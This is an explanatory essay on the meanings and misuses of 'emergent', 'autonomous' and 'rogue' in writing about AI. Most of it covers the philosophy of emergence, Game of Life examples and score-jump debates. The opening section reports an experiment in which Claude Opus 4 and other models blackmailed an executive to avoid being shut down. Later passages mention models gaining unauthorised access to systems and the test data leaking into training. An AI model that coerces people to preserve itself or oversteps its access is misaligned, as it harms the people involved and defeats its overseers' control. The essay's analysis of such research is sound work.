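# How "emergence", "autonomy" and related words are used and misused about AI

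## What do people mean when they say that AI behaviour "emerges"?

Researchers, companies and reporters use "emergent" for things an AI system does that nobody directly programmed. The philosopher George Henry Lewes coined the term in the 1870s, and scientists applied it to physical and biological systems long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Since about 2022 it has become standard in writing about language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it often appears near "autonomous" and "rogue". Writers who use one of these words to describe what a system did also suggest why it did it, often without meaning to.

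One experiment shows how widely the suggested causes can differ. In *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 report, the AI company Anthropic cast its model Claude Opus 4 as an email assistant at a fictional firm and instructed it to serve American interests. The firm's emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, and that he was about to shut the model down and replace it with a system that had opposite goals. In 96 of 100 runs, the model used the affair to blackmail him in an attempt to stop the shutdown. Anthropic put fifteen other models through the same scenario. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

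One way to describe this result is to say that the behaviour emerged. Anthropic wrote of an early demonstration with an older Claude model that the "strategic calculation emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". On this account, the cause is how a model reasons when something stands in the way of its goal. The natural remedy is to supervise such systems and keep them away from sensitive information, and Anthropic urged caution on both points.

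A year later, the company gave an explanation closer to "it was trained in". In *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, Anthropic's researchers considered whether their own later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it came from the model's initial training on a huge body of text and later training had failed to remove it. They now think the initial training was largely responsible. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*, quoted a company post that said the original source was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

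If that is right, the remedy is different training data. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same answers to include reasoning about values and ethics brought it down to 3%. In another trial, documents about Claude's intended character, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of their later training on a smaller model, and the rate fell only slightly. This is decent evidence that later training failed to remove the behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories about evil machines caused it. The success of the nicer stories doesn't settle the cause either, because they could reduce the behaviour even if something else produced it.

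Others think the test was set up wrongly. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the decent options, with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed to Anthropic's admission that its prompts placed many important pieces of information right next to each other. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi reports a stronger objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who seemed to think that blackmail would be the right thing for the model to do in some scenarios. Zvi and Anthropic both disagree. People who blame the scenario would improve the test rather than change the model.

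The essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that a result which recurs across every major developer's models is a real phenomenon, however odd the conditions. It overstates its case by putting every model's blackmail rate above 80%, when Anthropic's own chart has GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. But most of the sixteen models were above 60%, so the point mostly holds. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, which is evidence against the view that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

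These accounts can all be partly true. Text about scheming machines may supply the pattern, and a contrived scenario may draw it out. But the accounts lead people to do different work, and a good score afterwards won't necessarily show which one was right. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, but TyrunDemeg101, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed to a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the test.

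### How a language model comes to do anything

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A primer on emergence from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that these numbers start out random. *Training* automatically adjusts them, a little at a time, to improve the predictions. Programmers choose the network's structure and the learning procedure, but they don't type in facts, such as that apples grow on trees. They find out what the finished model can do by testing it.

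Much of that testing uses *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which let people compare models. *Scale* means the size of a model, the amount of its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. As scale grows, a model's skill at predicting text improves smoothly and predictably, but its scores on particular tasks change less smoothly.

Training happens in stages. The first, *pre-training*, uses an enormous quantity of text. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote of one of its own models that this stage gives broad knowledge but does not specify how the model should behave or solve long tasks. Everything after it is called *post-training*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds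 of answer more likely. When the scores are based on people's preferences, this is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

An *agent* is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account or a command line, running in a loop so that its outputs become actions. At the time of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's RLHF data consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included no examples of agents using tools, but the blackmail test put the model in the role of an agent.

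Rewards can have effects that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small example. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which must have looked spontaneous from outside. OpenAI's staff eventually found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples.

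### Five uses of one word

In its account of the goblins, OpenAI reports that the wider habit "emerged through transfer" from Nerdy training. Here "emerged" just means "appeared", and the sentence gives the cause. Much technical writing uses the word this way, which is fine, except that readers who know the grander meanings may think one of them is intended.

In the *surprise sense*, people call a behaviour emergent because observers did not expect or predict it. CSET quotes a voiceover from the television programme *60 Minutes* in which AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". People may well not have expected the skills, but that is a fact about the people. The voiceover also makes a claim about cause, that the systems taught themselves, which CSET points out was never part of any scientific definition of emergence. A headline like CBS News' *AI models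 are behaving unexpectedly*, from August 2026, describes the behaviour as unexpected without saying what caused it.

In the *untrained-for sense*, a behaviour is emergent if nobody deliberately trained the system to show it. Anthropic used the word this way in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit security flaws. The company said, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Mythos shock*, that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't easily check this. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the skills came from explicit and serious reinforcement learning.

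The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also broadens the claim, reporting that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own sentence is narrower, and would still be accurate if a developer had trained a model on plenty of security-related code without setting out to produce an attacker.

*Structural emergence* means that a system's parts have reorganised so that a shorter, higher-level description still predicts what the system does, whether or not anyone expected or intended this. The physicist John Hopfield gave an early example from neural networks in 1982. In his networks of simple artificial neurons, a memory is a stable pattern across the whole network, and the network can recover the rest of the pattern from a fragment. Someone who knows the stored memories can often predict where the network will settle without following every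 neuron. Finding out whether large language models contain anything comparable requires examining their internal workings, not just their behaviour.

The remaining use comes from research on language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on tests of these *emergent abilities* stay near the level of guessing until models reach some scale, and then jump. Three-digit addition is the usual example. The definition also includes some of the surprise sense, because Wei and colleagues required that nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from smaller models.

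This scale-jump use is the most common in the academic literature, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They support this claim with three citations but no count of uses. Their survey sets out definitions from Lewes onwards and adopts Wei's for its main review. They found the papers for that review by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model", which will mostly find people who had already taken up Wei's phrase. The survey is therefore good evidence of how researchers who write on "emergent abilities" use the term, but rather poor evidence of how anyone else does. For press usage, they offer only a "tacit consensus", without a source, that the word covers whatever a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text.

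That last usage is close to the untrained-for sense, and it covers nearly everything. CSET accepts that every ability a model acquires is emergent in the broad sense that students of complex systems use, since people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. That usage is reasonable, but it means the word can't distinguish blackmail or hacking from other abilities, because correct spelling is emergent too.

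Even careful writers shift between meanings of "emergent". Berti and colleagues adopt Wei's definition, which is based on scale, but their chapter on "emergent" harmful behaviours includes bad conduct that results from narrow fine-tuning or a little contaminated data, which need not involve scale. Their survey also notes that, for most of the 137 emergent abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued, nobody has yet looked for the internal mechanism that structural emergence would require.

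### Who uses these words, and for what

Researchers adopted the word "emergent" largely because they worried about failing to predict what models would be able to do. If a model can acquire a dangerous skill abruptly at some scale, its developer may have no safeguard ready. Policymakers came to share that worry, and later took up the dispute about it. When a later paper argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of scoring rule, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" the original work. As CSET describes it, the later paper showed that scores with partial credit rise smoothly, but did not deny that all-or-nothing scores may matter more in practice. The paper's argument was about jumps with scale and did not affect the question of structural emergence.

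Companies use these words to describe their products, and the same sentence can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous". Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accuses the company of turning its model's bad behaviour into hype and then blaming the internet for it. The accusation of hype is hard to prove because it concerns motive. The complaint about blame is stronger, since the developer chose the text and ran the training, and both "it emerged" and "it came from the internet" make that easy to forget. Anthropic did admit, however, that its own post-training had fallen short.

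Reporters often use stronger words than the companies do. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The Associated Press covered the disclosure in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), which also mentioned that the company's "rogue AI system" had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Companies also use milder terms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses "misconfiguration" to explain the open internet connection through which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests.

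Which of these uses does the evidence support, and do the others do any harm? People who hear "emergent" or "rogue" may fear that the machine has a hidden will when the problem is a badly chosen reward. The word "misconfiguration" could also mislead, by prompting someone to fix the network connection without asking why the model attacked what it reached through that connection.

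## When is something emergent, and when is it only surprising?

The word was ambiguous from the start. In *Resultants and Emergents*, Lewes (1875) distinguished two ways causes combine. Adding heat to heat produces a measurable increase in heat, which Lewes called a *resultant*. Heating several different substances may make one expand, another melt, a third crystallise and a fourth decompose. He called these effects *emergents* because they are unlike their causes and nobody can work them out by adding or subtracting.

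That is a claim about heat and matter. But the sentence in which he proposed the name, as The Information Philosopher quotes it, is about what people can work out. He would call an effect emergent where "we cannot always trace the steps of the process". One of his examples was water, whose properties don't reduce to those of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists have since traced many of the steps. So water is either as emergent as ever, because it is still nothing like the two gases, or much less emergent than in 1875, because people understand it better. Later writers have mostly had to choose between these answers, and they haven't all agreed.

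### Emergence as a gap in nature

British philosophers of the 1920s made a much stronger claim about the world. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, described an ideal he called Pure Mechanism, which Newton's theory of gravity almost meets. One law covers any pair of particles, and the pull of many particles on a single one is the sum of the pulls that each would exert alone. Emergentists thought that some wholes don't work like this, and that even someone who knew everything about the parts couldn't predict what the whole would do. Samuel Alexander wrote that life brings its own laws, which the investigator must accept with "natural piety", and that their existence "admits no explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*).

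The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* when nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and that if he is right, physics needs extra laws to connect brain states with experience. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also allows for a strong kind of emergence and argues that free will is an example.

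Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that the philosophers who defended it kept citing the same few papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most about twenty-five years old. This suggests that working scientists had found little use for the idea, though Bedau grants that it is logically possible.

There is even less reason to apply it to what a language model writes. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Kim (2024) points out that a neural network computes each layer's output from the layer before by ordinary arithmetic. The network's numbers, its input and any randomness that the programmers add completely determine the output. People call such networks black boxes because they can't easily say what the numbers mean, and Kim warns against taking this as evidence of some extra power. Whether a network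 could be conscious is a separate question, since Chalmers's argument is about experience rather than behaviour.

### Emergence without a gap

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) described a form of emergence in which everything still obeys the fundamental laws. He denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles can settle into arrangements that lack the symmetry of the laws they obey, and scientists need new concepts to describe those arrangements. This explains why chemistry isn't just applied particle physics, but it doesn't give a rule for deciding whether a particular thing is emergent.

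Bedau's definition applies to systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next by a fixed procedure. A large-scale property of such a system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from that procedure and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation", which means working through the steps in order because no shortcut exists.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that, at every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours were. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, is a connected clump of five living cells. It spreads, scatters debris and throws off smaller moving patterns. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether the number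 of living cells would grow for ever was to run the game. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. He says that even a being with unlimited knowledge would have to run the steps, though it could run them faster.

This definition has the great merit of not depending on who is watching. But Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, only the evidence that nobody has found one. The definition is also extremely broad. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might well be weakly emergent from its molecules, and this doesn't bother him, because he thinks emergence is the rule rather than the exception. That breadth is fine for studying complex systems in general, but it makes the word as useless as CSET's broad sense for singling out odd behaviour in a language model, since people generally have to run a model to find out what it will write.

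### How surprise became part of the definition

Chalmers also uses the phrase "weak emergence" and recommends Bedau's discussion of it, but he defines it differently: a phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are "unexpected" given the principles of the lower level. He wrote this for an informal workshop, but the later published wording quoted by Closer To Truth keeps "unexpected", which suggests the word was not chosen in haste.

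The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the *glider*, the most famous pattern in the Game of Life. It consists of five living cells that pass through four phases and then repeat, one cell further along a diagonal. Chalmers gives gliders as his clear case of weak emergence, since someone who knew only the rule for single cells might never expect them. But Bedau says that anyone who examines a few simple patterns, including the glider, can derive their exact behaviour indefinitely far ahead, so a lone glider seems to fail his test. The question of whether a random scatter of cells will soon produce a glider does pass, because in general nobody can tell without running the game.

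Chalmers acknowledges that his definition makes emergence subjective. He appended a note he wrote as a graduate student in 1990, in which he calls emergence "a psychological property" that depends on what interests an observer and what the observer finds hard to deduce. The last of the six definitions he considers there counts interesting properties "not included in the goals of the designer". Anthropic used the word in nearly this sense for behaviour that its hacking model was not trained to show. Reporters therefore did not invent the two loosest uses of "emergent" in writing about AI, since both have precedents in serious philosophy.

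In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère made surprise part of a formal test for emergence. They worked in artificial life, where people build simulated creatures and watch what they do, and they thought colleagues were calling anything unexpected "emergent" without bothering to find the cause. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* sets three conditions. The designer has built the system by describing local interactions in one language. An observer who fully understands that design describes the running system in another language. The link between the two descriptions is so far from obvious that the observer is still surprised.

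Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four examples. Simulated wasps that follow a table of local rules and build nests much like those of real wasps pass the test. So does Langton's ant, a dot that turns left or right according to the colour of the square it lands on and eventually starts building an endless repeating "highway". A robot that follows walls by combining two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, fails because anyone who knows about the two behaviours can predict that it will follow walls. The fourth example is a flock of simulated birds, each of which keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and stays near them. The flock parts around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. Ronald and colleagues say that this was clearly emergent in 1987, when it was new, but arguably isn't any more, because so many people in computer graphics have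 used the technique.

This last verdict is hard to accept, because nothing about the birds changed after 1987. The researchers do say that brief amazement isn't enough and that what matters is how hard the observer finds it to connect the two descriptions, a qualification that Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeated. But that difficulty is still a fact about the observer, and a good tutorial can remove it.

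The test also has trouble excluding ordinary bugs. The paper opens with a bank's accounting program that starts behaving unexpectedly, and the programmer simply debugs it; nobody would call the behavior emergent. Yet a stubborn bug of this kind might well meet all three conditions. Programmers wrote the software as interacting pieces of code, the bank's staff describe the result in terms of missing money, and for weeks even the people who understand the design can't see how the code produces that result.

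### Reserving the word for structure

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would drop surprise altogether. In their field, the study of complex systems, they say emergence involves at least both *coarse-graining* and compression. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones. Compression gives the shorter but still predictive description that structural emergence requires. Physicists call a set of rules an *effective theory* when it makes good predictions using only the summary variables. For example, an engineer studying water in a pipe can use the equations of fluid dynamics, which involve bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of each molecule.

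In one of Bedau's examples, a random scatter of living cells has begun to produce a glider by step 26. Until then, predicting what happens in that corner of the grid requires tracking every cell in it. Once the glider is clear of the debris, a person can predict its movement from only its position, direction and phase (which of its four shapes it currently has). If it starts at the beginning of its cycle, then after *t* steps it has moved *t*/4 cells along its diagonal, rounded down, and the remainder gives its phase. After 400 steps it has moved 100 cells, and after 403 steps it has still moved 100 cells but is in its last phase.

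Recalculating every cell at every step gives the same answer as the short rule. The trip fits in a square of 103 by 103 cells, or 10,609 in total, so a program would make more than four million updates to get what the rule gives in one line of arithmetic. The rule holds only while nothing else gets in the glider's way. Within that limit, it works equally well for a person who has never seen a glider and for one who has seen thousands, so the glider is still emergent after it has stopped being surprising.

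Whole-grid properties of the Game of Life behave similarly, though the evidence is weaker. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models using only grid-wide averages predicted such properties easily, while a model he built up from the cells did significantly worse. However, he had fitted the successful models to simulation results after the fact, so their success is less impressive than the glider rule's. The "strong emergence" of his title also falls outside Chalmers's definition, because the rule and the starting grid still determine every later cell.

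With surprise and structure pulled apart, there are four possible combinations.

| | Surprises the observer | Doesn't surprise the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts have organised so that a shorter, higher-level description predicts them** | A glider, for someone who knows only the rule for single cells | The same glider, for someone who has watched a full cycle; simulated flocking today |
| **No such organisation** | A bank program that loses money because of one faulty line | A calculator that gives the right sum |

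The programmer who finds the faulty line has explained the missing money by looking more closely at the details, which is the opposite of what happens with the glider. But not every malfunction is a mere bug. Chalmers's note borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter about a computer system that overloads when around 35 people are using it. Nobody wrote the number 35 into the design, but you can predict the overload from the number of users without following each person's program. That failure belongs in the top row, and there may be no single faulty line to find.

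Krakauer and colleagues add five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- *Scaling*: adding more parts of the same general sort produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- *Compression*: the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
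- *Novel bases*: the system arrives at a small internal "alphabet" from which it can encode many regularities.
- *Generalisation*: what the system acquires on one task helps it with different tasks.

"At least some" is rather loose, and whether something counts as emergent depends mostly on the minimum requirement of coarse-graining with predictive compression. But the list does make clear that abrupt change, which can accompany emergence, counts towards it only when the system has reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that does nothing useful until someone adds its final control loop. Its performance then jumps without anything having emerged.

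### Where the knowledge comes from

Language models are a harder case than gliders. In physics and chemistry, simple parts interacting in simple ways produce complicated behaviour, which Krakauer and colleagues call *knowledge-out* emergence. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no designer or selection process aimed at that result. Brains, economies and language models take in huge amounts of structure from complicated surroundings, and any emergence in them is *knowledge-in*. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, so there is much less reason to think that any of its abilities arose without being selected for.

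"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" accepts that knowledge-in systems can show emergence. Its examples include flocks, ant trails and the kind of memory network that Hopfield described in 1982. In each case, scientists can point to both a large-scale pattern and the local mechanism that produces it. A list of impressive things a chatbot can do describes only the pattern.

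Their argument seems weaker where it excludes calculators. They concede that every engineered system has to ignore microscopic detail to work, which means that a calculator also has a short, predictive, higher-level description, namely arithmetic. They leave calculators out because engineers designed them to do sums, and they say the same of any behaviour that extensive training has "programmed" into a model. But this makes emergence depend on the designer's intentions, when the definition was supposed to be about structure. Two identical networks could differ in whether their arithmetic was emergent, just because one developer had wanted it and the other hadn't.

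The paper gives a better reason near its end. If a model absorbs enough detail, it may end up with some internal element for every detail of the outside world, and then it contains no coarse-grained model. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add. A network could in principle store an answer for each pair, or it could carry out something like the schoolroom method of adding columns and carrying. Only the second network has a compact procedure that a person could describe without listing the answers, and this is true whether or not anyone trained it to add. Both networks would get full marks on the same test, so telling them apart takes evidence from inside the network.

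### Does the word explain anything?

Some critics would rather get rid of the word "emergence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, argued in the 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that people use it to feel that they have explained something when they haven't. Taken literally, he says, the word covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash "an emergent phenomenon" explains it no better than saying that it isn't a quark. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the claim changes, or replacing it with "magic" to see whether the reader knows any less about what will happen.

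This is a good objection to a lot of real usage. Alexander advised accepting life's special laws with natural piety because they had no explanation, which is almost exactly the attitude Yudkowsky is attacking. The artificial-life researchers had the same complaint about their own colleagues.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" is more informative than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it adds that the whole has properties its parts lack. That is true, but it adds very little. Chalmers had already rejected this definition because filing cabinets and decks of cards would satisfy it. Kim compares a neural network with a building, which gives shelter although no single brick does. The same objection applies here. The comparison shows that a network's abilities needn't be mysterious, but it doesn't help anyone predict what they will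 be.

*Is Emergence Magic?* criticises Yudkowsky for taking on weak versions of emergence instead of its best defenders. It describes an exchange in which someone told him that superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples of emergence. He agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. He was right that the label alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but physicists who study magnets also have a summary variable, the magnetisation of the whole piece of metal, and a theory of how it changes with temperature. The same variable describes the metal whether or not it is magnetic, and someone who knows the temperature can predict which it will be.

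A structural claim is informative because people can use its variables to predict and to intervene. Bedau mentions patterns in the Game of Life called eaters, which destroy any glider that runs into them. Someone who knows a glider's position and direction can stop it by putting an eater in its path, without thinking about individual cells. People have also combined eaters with patterns that emit gliders to make logic gates, and Conway proved that such gates could form a general-purpose computer.

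Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence", but he accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a specific explanatory model with moving parts follows. The structural definition more or less turns that condition into a rule. Anthropic uses the phrase he accepts when it says that its model's strategic calculation emerged from the model's reasoning, but it doesn't provide such an explanation. It doesn't specify which quantities inside the system would have to change for the blackmail to stop.

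By that standard, calling a behaviour "emergent" because it was surprising tells us only about the people it surprised. That can be useful, since a developer who keeps being surprised has a poor method of forecasting, but the word "unexpected" is enough. When "emergent" means that a company didn't train its model to do something, "we didn't train it to do this" is plainer and easier to challenge. Strong emergence would be a major discovery, but nothing in a language model's output requires it as an explanation, and Bedau's weak emergence covers too much to distinguish any behaviour as special. Structural emergence is the sense most worth keeping. It is also the most demanding, because anyone who claims it has to name the summary variables and show that they predict the system's behaviour.

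People can also check whether something is emergent in the scale-jump sense by looking at the shape of a curve, but a jump in scores doesn't necessarily mean that anything inside the network has reorganised.

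## Do sudden jumps in test scores show emergence?

Most claims that language models acquire abilities in sudden jumps go back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). Other researchers have cited it more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of how different sciences use the idea. Wei and colleagues described emergence in general as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", an idea they traced to Anderson's 1972 essay. In language models, the quantitative change was an increase in the number of parameters, and going from guessing at sums to getting them right looked like a qualitative change.

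They looked for such changes in published results for several families of models, each containing models of different sizes. Each point on their graphs is one model, with the computation used to train it on the horizontal axis and its score on a task on the vertical axis. In the main set of tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples and a new one for the model to complete without further training. An emergent ability appears on the graph as a flat stretch followed by a jump.

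Three-digit addition shows the pattern clearly. Krakauer and colleagues, citing figures from the survey by Berti and colleagues, report that a model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. But the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the middle one, and the figures include no model in between, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy jumped at a particular size or rose steadily between the two.

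### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules create many of the jumps. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token, and is lower when the model gives the right token a higher probability. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow.

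For illustration, they suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token of (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as *N* grows. Since loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, that probability is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer is *n* tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is roughly *p*ⁿ.

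For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The first improvement, from 0.50 to 0.80, removes three of the five mistakes but raises the score only from almost nothing to 11%. Removing nearly all of the other two raises it to 90%. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the ability had appeared late and suddenly.

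Small tests make this worse. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a 200-question test, so the ability looks absent when it is only rare.

The same reasoning works on the three-digit sums. Suppose that every answer had three digits and that the model got each digit right or wrong independently. Overall scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then mean that it got about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. For each doubling in model size, accuracy per digit rises slightly more between the first two models than between the last two, so the late jump disappears. This is only a rough check, because real sums sometimes have four-digit answers and real errors aren't independent, but it shows that a jump in overall scores is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

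Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They marked the same answers in two ways. Under all-or-nothing marking, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under all-or-nothing marking.

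They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred scoring measures, at most 5 showed possible emergent abilities. In a separate list that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two measures. These were exact match, the all-or-nothing rule in the table, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a full mark if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. On a two-option question, a model can go from no mark to a full mark when its probability for the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

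The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a benchmark that relied mostly on two measures would show most of its jumps under those two anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could be flukes, given about a million combinations of task, measure and model family. Their own rough counts of 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 families give only 88,000 combinations, though that is still plenty for some flukes to occur.

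Their experiments with images are more convincing, because the researchers produced jumps on purpose. As far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in vision models. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every character in a set was classified correctly.

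Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact-match scoring may disguise gradual improvement as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers in which errors can accumulate. The multiple-choice argument is a partial answer to this objection.

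Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Their paper therefore doesn't support an article from HAI, Stanford's AI research institute, which suggested that the paper might end worries about unpredictable emergent capabilities.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Size turned out to be a poor basis for comparing models. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their loss during pre-training. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English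 and Chinese text, then tested the models, many of them at several points during training, on twelve sets of questions.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Based on these results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

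The threshold also remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking on the two exams with smoother measures. One was the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Another was the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to make the jumps in LaMDA, a Google model family, disappear. Du and colleagues also saw it improve smoothly while loss was still above the threshold, but they noted that this needn't mean a model is getting better at the exam. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, whatever the question, gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Their models did no better than that until loss reached the threshold.

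So a Brier curve can be smooth because a model is learning to be less confident in its wrong answers, without learning which answers are right. This may have happened with some of LaMDA's curves too. The possibility is a good reply to the mirage argument, since it shows that a smoother measure isn't automatically a better measure of the ability people care about.

However, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually after the threshold rather than leaping. The agreement between the four sets is also less impressive than it sounds, because two are broad academic exams and the other two are the same school-style maths problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues warn that losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so another developer couldn't watch for 2.2 in their own models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*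 (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different task, recalling sequences from earlier in the input. Models of different sizes mostly acquired each part of the skill at about the same loss, although the smallest was an exception on one part.

### One skill behind many abilities?

Lu and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation, based on *in-context learning*, which means using instructions or examples in a prompt without changing the model's parameters. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, larger models get predictably better at in-context learning, later training makes them better at following instructions, and the supposedly separate emergent abilities result from these improvements. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) puts Lu and colleagues' conclusion more bluntly, saying that the language abilities in question are not truly emergent.

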